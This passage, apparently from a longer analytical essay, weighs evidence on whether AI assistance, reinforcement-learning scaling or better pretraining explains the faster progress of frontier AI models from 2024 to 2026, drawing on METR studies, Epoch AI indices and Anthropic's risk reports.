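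*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides a little evidence on whether the missing tasks really were so different. It reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, but even on those tasks it didn't help very much. The tasks they never submitted could still have had larger speed-ups.

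METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

### What workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, founders and 71 researchers. It asked them how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, based on memory, and a factor of 2 for March 2026. The median prediction for March 2027 was a factor of 2.5.

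METR asked about value because speed can mislead. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer writes four documents and eight code changes in the same hours. The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The gain in value lies between these figures. If the engineer needs both documents and code changes, and value is the square root of their product, the gain is 1.41.

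The gap between gains in speed and gains in value widens as AI gets faster, because people start doing things that weren't worth the time before. A researcher might spend an hour building a polished dashboard that would once have taken a week, without improving their research much. Calculating overall progress requires the gain in value. In METR's survey, respondents' median estimate of the uplift was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 on the three questions about value.

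Even the value estimates are probably too high. The recalled figure of 1.3 for March 2025 matches the gain that developers in the first trial believed they were getting from AI at about that time, when it was actually slowing them down. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the finished work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

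The sample was also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. The figure also relies on people's memory of how useful a tool was a year earlier, rather than on measurements. Still, most of these problems would make the figure too high, so 1.3 is a generous estimate of the typical uplift in early 2025. It could be too low for the leading labs, whose staff have better models and more practice in using them.

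### Inside the labs

The most useful figures from inside a lab are about code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each engineer added per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. The company describes earlier AI help as short snippets that people copied from a chatbot.

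The flat output is a serious problem for the AI-assistance explanation in 2024. If AI had tripled what Anthropic's engineers could do that year, they would surely have written more code. AI could still have helped somewhat, because engineers could have used the time they saved to think, or the code could have become harder to write as the company grew. But these effects would probably not hide a threefold uplift. Whitfill and Wu assumed in their economic analysis that AI did none of the labs' research work before 2025, which they considered very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

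Kwa reports that by the last quarter of 2025, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else, so the uplift is the square root of 2.5, or 1.58. But AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, tasks done with AI produced about 1.83 times as much code, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, code output would really have risen 1.37-fold, and the uplift would be only 1.17.

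Staff surveys at Anthropic give higher figures. In one, researchers claimed by December 2025 to be more than twice as productive. But METR (2026), reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, thought that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also said that, in its own experience, accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Questions about the past are even harder to answer accurately. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked employees what percentage of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier, so any trend drawn from it depends partly on memory.

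The next table applies the formula to the main estimates, assuming that half of progress comes from algorithms and that labour and compute have equal weights. It treats the results of the two developer trials as though they applied to all of a researcher's work.

| Estimate | Period | Uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
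| Survey, from memory | March 2025 | 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Code output at Anthropic | Late 2025 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Survey, current | March 2026 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

None of these estimates reaches 1.4, and the largest comes from a time when progress had already been fast for nearly two years. METR found a much larger effect at Anthropic in October 2026, but that was too late to have sped up the development of the 2024 models.

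### The best case for AI assistance

Participants in these studies used models that anyone could buy, while lab researchers often have access to new models before their release. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of the public. If uplift from public models grew steadily from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 a year later, the lab's uplift would have been 1.5 in March 2025 and about 2.1 by December. With the usual assumptions, overall progress would have been 11% faster in March and 22% faster in December.

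Early access helps the argument much less for 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a time horizon of five or six minutes. A researcher with an equally good model in January could get help with a function or an error message, but could not delegate an experiment to it.

Faster researchers may also matter more than the formula allows. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask the reader to imagine a lab with the same total computation as today's but fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects that lab to make far less progress should also expect much more progress from a lab with many fast researchers. Fast researchers can choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn from each result before starting the next. If this argument is right, labour should have a weight above 0.5.

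Combining several favourable assumptions brings the estimate closer to the observed speed-up. With an uplift of 2, a labour weight of 0.55 and two thirds of progress coming from algorithms, overall progress would run 1.31 times as fast, which is just inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3.1. If experiment compute didn't matter and half of progress came from algorithms, the same uplift would give 1.5. But the faster trend began in 2024, and an uplift of 2 is plausible only towards the end of 2025, and only if people's own estimates are roughly right.

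One argument is that AI contributes to new models without making any researcher faster. A model can write practice problems for another model, mark answers that no program can check, or produce worked solutions for a smaller model to copy. It can also help build training environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise using software. Timing programmers on bug fixes measures almost none of this work. One could count it as extra labour, as Whitfill and Wu do in their model of a future AI that can replace human researchers. Total labour is then the number of human researchers plus the number of AI workers the lab can run. For an uplift of 3.2, the AI workers would have to contribute 2.2 times as much as the humans.

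They might have done so already by 2024 if we measure their help in hours of work. A model that marks a million answers in a day does the work of thousands of people. But before such models existed, no lab would have paid thousands of people to mark those answers, so counting hours overstates the value of the work, as it does for the engineer's dashboard. The value depends on how much worse the finished model would have been without that work, and labs haven't published enough for outsiders to estimate this.

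The early gains probably didn't depend on AI-written data or AI marking, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly with only ordinary programs marking its answers. Both may have become much more important later, when labs wanted to train on longer and less tidy tasks.

AI has also improved algorithms directly in documented cases, but the early improvements were small. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, found improvements in 2025 that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. If a lab normally triples its algorithmic efficiency every year, a 1% gain is worth about three days of progress.

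Forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research have also mostly favored other explanations for the 2024 speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, wrote in December 2025 that AI might already be speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but he found it very plausible that the labs' rapid scaling of reinforcement learning had caused the steeper trend since 2024.

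Using AI to write and mark training problems also makes the two explanations harder to separate. If a model writes the problems that a reasoning model is trained on, the gain comes from both reasoning training and AI assistance. Measuring each one's share would require training the same model on human-written problems and comparing the results.

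## Should a one-time change of training method have stopped paying off by now?

The easiest gains from the new training method should have run out by the middle of 2026 at the latest. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training compute, and labs could multiply it quickly only until it became a large share. Several forecasters therefore expected progress to slow in 2026, but it hasn't. The best ECI score kept rising by about 14 points a year until June, stalled over the summer, and jumped well above the trend in the autumn. Better training methods and better pretrained models could explain the continued progress. AI help was probably too small to explain it alone, at least in the first half of the year.

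### How one change can steepen the trend for a year

Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a lab's training compute. The lab increases it tenfold every five months, while its total training compute grows fourfold a year. After $t$ months the share is

$$s(t) = 0.01 \times \frac{10^{t/5}}{4^{t/12}}$$

Reinforcement learning's share of total compute passes 50% after about eleven months and would reach 100% after about thirteen. By then, compute for reinforcement learning would have grown almost 470-fold and total compute less than fivefold. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, which is fourfold a year.

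In OpenAI's graphs for o1, each tenfold increase in compute brought roughly the same gain. The lab in the example gets 2.4 tenfold increases a year while the share is growing, and 0.6 a year afterwards. If other improvements add 6 ECI points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, and reinforcement learning supplies the other 8 of the observed 14, then each tenfold increase is worth 3.3 points. Once the share stops growing, reinforcement learning would add only 2 points a year, and the total would fall from 14 to 8, almost exactly the pace that Epoch AI measured before April 2024.

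Labs have published few of the real figures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Josh You, 2025) collects the available evidence. OpenAI said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, which almost certainly meant compute for reinforcement learning. It is less clear how large reinforcement learning was relative to pretraining at the start. The Epoch report used an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues' figure, based on GPU-hours, was 3.75%. Nvidia spent less than 1% on a model with similar scores, but that model had first learned from R1's written solutions.

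The time until the share reaches 100% depends on both numbers:

| Share at the start | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 months | 20 months |
| 1% | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3.75% | 7 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 3–4 months | 5 months |

If we count from the release of the full o1 in December 2024, even the slowest case ends in August 2026, and most end in 2025. The few later figures fit this. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. In 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported that 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 model went into reinforcement learning and other additional training of an open model, a share too large to double.

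### The forecasts of a slowdown

Josh You expected reinforcement learning compute to catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and thought that progress might slow after that. Labs might also run short of hard problems with checkable answers, and the side experiments needed to find a good training recipe might cost far more than the final run. But Josh You also thought that reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains so far.

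Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same situation in January 2025, writing that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases. At one every five months, they would take fifteen months, until April 2026. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated the warning that the exceptional growth of 2024 and 2025 could soon slow.

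*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compared how much OpenAI's o1 improved with more inference compute and with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its two o1 graphs, but Ord judged that each covered a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. Because the second line is about half as steep, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's graph for o3 was consistent with this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

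This is a poor rate of return, and Ord argued that labs accepted it only because the early increases cost almost nothing:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Cost of the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% more |
| 100% | 2 | 82% more |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times as much |

In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the third row. He thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump beyond GPT-5, but that cheap scaling would then end.

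In February 2026 another forecaster applied similar reasoning to time horizons, which had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The forecaster predicted that growth would start to slow in 2026 and that horizons would again be doubling only every seven months in 2027. But even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months, a gain equal to two extra years of progress at the older pace.

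The ECI scores are consistent with Greenblatt's remark in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1, and GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3. If GPT-5 had about ten times o3's reinforcement learning, as Ord inferred from how many tokens each model needed, a tenfold increase added at most three or four points, even if none of the gain came from other improvements. Greenblatt's remark is usually a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning is very powerful, but it also means that progress would slow less when the cheap increases ended.

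### How solid is the poor rate of return?

Ord's estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on graphs with unnumbered axes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) raised this objection and a more important one, that the slope depends on the training method. In smaller published experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer recipe as with GRPO, the method behind R1. When OpenAI trained o1, reinforcement learning was a small part of the training cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient, and the early graphs probably show an inefficient version of the method.

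Longer answers may also account for part of the shallow slope. In DeepSeek's training run, answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the compute needed for each step grows in the same way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic axis. Ord made this calculation in the comments under a repost of *How well does RL scale?*, in reply to a commenter called Jacob, who then pointed out that labs could limit the growth in length.

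Jacob also expected better data to restore some of the pace of improvement. While reinforcement learning was cheap, it made sense for labs to add compute and reuse the same problems, even if the model began to overfit to them. Once compute becomes the main expense, spending on more and better problems is more worthwhile. This seems right to me, and labs have acted accordingly. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments.

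### Did the gains come from spending more on each task?

Labs can also get better results by spending more on inference compute, and these gains might run out too. Ord found that when a pretrained model became a reasoning model, most of the gain came from using chains of thought about 30 times as long. A lab pays for training once but for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. If longer and longer reasoning drove the time horizon up, agents would eventually cost more than the people they replace.

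Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that a METR chart of time horizon against spending gives moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was partly responsible for METR's trend. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need to do it. At their most economical, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. On tasks near the limit of their ability they cost much more, about $350 per hour for o3. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be too high because METR had estimated them from o1's.

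Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that larger tasks ought to cost more. Suppose an agent spends $3 on a task for which a person would charge $100, and its successor spends $24 on an $800 task. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but both agents cost 3% as much as a person. Only a rise in that percentage uses up the agents' limited cost advantage. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, although some advances, such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on one. Greenblatt added in the comments that METR's curves show how agents perform when cut off early, and that an agent told to economise would probably do better for the same money.

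The data mostly support Greenblatt. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, an analysis of METR's published runs, compared the cost of successful attempts with that of human labour. On tasks near each model's 50% horizon, the leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share showed no upward trend across models. The analysis then counted a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human price. Horizons still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, even when the limit was one thirty-second of that price.

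The two sides differ so much because they calculate hourly cost differently. A successful GPT-5 attempt at a task of one to two hours typically cost $1.29. Reaching a horizon of that length on METR's chart takes a budget of more than $10 per task, because successes on much longer and more expensive tasks also raise the fitted horizon. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

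Successful attempts are likely to be the cheap ones, so 3% probably underestimates the typical cost. Still, the trend stayed flat when the analysis included failures. According to Epoch AI, the price of any given ability also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Longer thinking was a large part of the jump to reasoning models in 2024, but since then it doesn't seem to have pushed costs towards a limit, at least on METR's tasks.

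### A model in which horizons follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a pessimistic forecast without considering reinforcement learning at all. In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$, and algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

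$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing the second equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate is constant only if $E^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ grow equally fast, and the model settles into that state within months. Efficiency then grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate $g_{\text{compute}}$, the horizon grows at the rate

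$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

The number $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, both horizons and compute grew at steady rates, so Whitfill and colleagues treat everything that multiplies $g_{\text{compute}}$ as a constant. Under that assumption, if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

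They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ mainly in size. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They then made a forecast from OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 on the old trend, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on that trend.

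The speed-up since 2024 is hard to reconcile with the model. By METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, horizon growth rose from about 3.3-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Compute could explain this only if its growth had also sped up greatly, and there is little sign that it did. You put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that total spending on compute was growing at a similar rate, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

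Something else in the equation must therefore have changed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency normally improves about 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing fourfold and $\gamma$ fixed, a 6.9-fold growth in horizons would require efficiency to improve about 18-fold a year. Alternatively, $\gamma$ may have risen, because models that check their work get more out of each unit of compute. Reasoning training could have changed either efficiency or $\gamma$, while AI help could only have raised efficiency. Even that effect is missing from the basic model, in which experiment compute is the only limit on research.

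The model also treats all training compute alike. Total compute grew fourfold a year, but compute for reinforcement learning may have grown at a rate of a thousandfold a year between o1 and o3. A model fitted to the total can't capture that faster growth. The warning drawn from the model probably still holds for later years, because once every stage of training grows at the same rate as the total, slower growth in the total means slower growth in every stage.

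### The public record in 2026

If the cheap increases had ended in late 2025 and nothing had replaced them, the ECI should have returned to something like 8.3 points a year. The next table starts both paths from Epoch AI's trend line on 1 January 2026:

| Date | Fast trend continues | Return to 8.3 points a year | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 155.8 | 155.8 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
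| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 159.4 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 1 September 2026 | 165.2 | 161.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 162.9 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

There was no slowdown in the first half of 2026. The best score rose 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, and 15 points a year from then until Fable 5. The evidence was still fairly weak in June, because Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 just includes the slower path.

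Over the summer, results seemed to support the forecasters. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July and scored slightly below Fable 5. By 1 September no model had set a record for almost three months, and the best score was closer to the slow path than to the fast one.

Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, about 3 points above the fast trend. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, 6 points above the trend and 11 above the slower path. The upper limit of the trend's 90% prediction interval for that day is about 173.9. A single model at the edge of the interval could be luck, but Epoch reported a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. Growth in time horizons hadn't slowed either, and they were doubling every 3.6 months in November.

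The forecast of a slowdown by the end of 2026 was therefore wrong, at least for these two measures. This is evidence against the simplest version of the reasoning-model explanation, in which labs raised one kind of spending from a low base and everything else went on as before. It doesn't show that AI help took over as the cause of faster progress.

### What could have kept the pace up

Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow. Once it uses a large share of training compute, labs can't add compute to it as quickly, but they can still improve the method, write better problems and extend the training to new kinds of work. They may also have had more compute to shift into training than the forecasts assumed. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A lab that spends a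 quarter of that compute on its final run could, in principle, make the run four times as large without buying more chips. That equals a year of normal growth, but it would leave no compute for experiments.

This explanation fits the first half of 2026 best. If the method's gains had been fading, progress should have slowed between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but the records show no slowdown. Steady improvements in technique would also have had to make up for the lost compute growth at about the right rate each month, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence.

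Another possibility is that pretraining began to contribute again. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through later training. GPT-4o scored 128.8 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150. If SemiAnalysis is right, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, the whole 21-point gain came from reinforcement learning, other training after pretraining and longer thinking. That would strongly support the reasoning-model explanation up to August 2025.

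It would also mean that OpenAI had skipped a year and a half of improvements to its pretrained model. At 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models, those improvements are worth about 9 points, which a lab could gain quickly by catching up. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to large bets on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The gains from the two may even multiply. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining also improved the results of later reinforcement learning, and Khatri and colleagues similarly found that larger models have higher ceilings.

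Better pretrained models fit the autumn jump well, since they would produce a large gain all at once. But nothing comparable is public about how Anthropic pretrained its models, so the catch-up explanation for Fable 5.2, which set the record, is a guess by analogy.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI help could have contributed. If the underlying pace had fallen to 8 points a year, overall progress would have to run 1.75 times as fast to keep it at 14. If half of progress comes from algorithms, and labour and compute have equal weights, each researcher would have to get about six times as much done. Technical workers in METR's survey put the gain at a factor of 2 in March 2026, which would raise 8 points a year to 9.7. AI help could therefore have supplied fewer than 2 of the 6 missing points. Even that may be too high, because the models released that spring came partly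 from research done in 2025, when AI helped less.

The autumn is harder to judge this way. Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points more than Fable 5 after five months, about twice the gain the trend would have produced. Epoch updates the index as new results come in, so scores published months apart may not be exactly comparable, but this probably explains little of the difference. A one-off gain from better pretraining would raise scores once and leave later growth at about 14 points a year, whereas growing help from AI would keep making growth faster. Only a few models have set records since the summer, so the public scores are consistent with both explanations.

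## Has progress sped up again since late 2025, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic has probably been improving its models faster since late 2025, perhaps at twice its earlier pace, and by autumn 2026 AI help was probably a large part of the reason. The evidence for both claims is weak. METR's estimate of the speed-up drops from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when it includes other developers' models, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's public report. Publicly reported gains in researchers' productivity can account for about a third of a 1.9-fold speed-up, though they could account for most of a 1.4-fold one.

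### The jump at Mythos Preview

The first strong sign that progress had sped up again was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Under its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic watches for AI that fits two years of progress into one. So it had to work out whether its progress had sped up and, if so, whether AI was the cause.

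To test whether progress had sped up, Anthropic plotted its models' AECI scores by date in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. It chose a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the models before that date and another to the later ones. The slope ratio, which is the second slope divided by the first, ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the breakpoint.

A single model far above the old trend can produce a range that wide. Suppose a lab releases a model every three months, and each scores 3 points higher than the one before, except the newest, which scores 9 points higher. From these same scores, the slope ratio is 3 if the second line covers only the last two models, 2 if it covers the last three, and 1.4 if it covers the last five. Anthropic's lowest figure was still well above 1, so Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend, but the ratio couldn't show whether later models would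 be too.

Anthropic accepted that the gains were above its earlier trend and credited them to human research. The timing supports this explanation, because staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the research behind it therefore relied on weaker models such as Opus 4.5. By the earlier estimate from code output, AI was making Anthropic's overall progress only about 13% faster at the end of 2025.

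In the first weeks, some Anthropic employees believed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic looked into these cases, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and that sometimes the model had just carried out a person's plan reliably. According to a passage Kwa quotes from the system card, AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling and was mostly on engineering, not research judgement. But Anthropic held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

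*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into a rise in time horizon from 12 hours to 87, or 2.86 doublings in two months. METR's measurement for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an upper limit of 55. Either the conversion exaggerates the jump, or METR's tasks were too short to show all of it.

Then Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, and if AI had sped up the company's research overall, Opus should have improved faster too. In the spring of 2026, the evidence looked more like a one-time jump from a larger model than a faster rate of progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, also considered a fluke, catching up after a slow period, and help from AI as explanations.

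### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A later study covered more models and had much better access. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

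The baseline matters a great deal here. March 2024 to October 2025 already contains the reasoning-model era, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's own first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So METR wasn't measuring the 2024 speed-up a second time. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, read the new trend off METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which puts the old one at about 15. On Epoch AI's public index, reasoning models have gained about 14 a year and the older kind gained 6. (The two indexes don't match exactly. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch's and 179.4 on Anthropic's.)

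Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave METR factors from 1.1 to 2.9. A factor of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate what they could do, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

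Unreleased models strengthen the case for a steeper slope. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

dprkay tried fits that allow for both a jump and a new slope. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. With a ten-week delay, to allow researchers time to benefit from the new model, it was 1.69 times. dprkay's tentative conclusion was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. These are redrawings of someone else's chart, with an AI model's help, but they show how much of the 1.9 depends on forcing one straight line through the whole period.

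The fast trend has continued since METR's visit. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that an Anthropic model still in internal use in November scores 186.3 on the AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At 29 points a year, that is about twelve weeks of progress. Another commenter calculated that the new model's score was about what the recent pace of Opus models would predict.

### Where the 80% comes from

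METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said this judgement was substantially uncertain. It thought non-AI factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions. Even the full evidence would probably not settle the matter, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

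There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens, and its team had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

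The 80% figure refers to people working faster with AI. METR did not find that AI was improving itself. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

The timing is a little awkward, however. If scores have followed one straight line since October 2025, the extra pace has been 0.9 times the old rate throughout. By the code figures, AI supplied only about 0.13 of that 0.9 in late 2025, and other factors supplied 0.77. If AI now supplies 80% of the extra pace, or 0.72, the other factors have shrunk to 0.18, which means they faded about as fast as AI's help grew. That is possible, but it seems more natural to think that something else produced a jump around the time of Mythos Preview and that AI then steepened the slope, as in dprkay's fits.

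### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that the company added to its products and systems.

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators, and describing that as "not yet 2" is accurate but misleading.

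METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, the current rules set two conditions for meeting it. Progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already has.

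The rules require only that AI be a plausible cause. A company could meet that standard even if AI caused half of the acceleration or less, so crossing the threshold wouldn't confirm METR's 80%.

### How much more do researchers get done?

The other way to estimate AI's share is to start from what individual researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

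Kwa worked out what eight times the code would mean if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Taking the square root, as with the 2.5-fold figure earlier, gives an uplift of 2.83. One can object that this assumes a particular relation between coding and other work. Extra code may be nearly useless without more thinking, or it may partly replace thinking. To allow for this, Kwa used a more general model:

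$$U = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^{\sigma-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

$U$ is the uplift, $M$ is the increase in code output, and $g$ is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding. The elasticity $\sigma$ is low when coding and other work need each other and high when one can replace the other. Setting $M$ to 8 gives:

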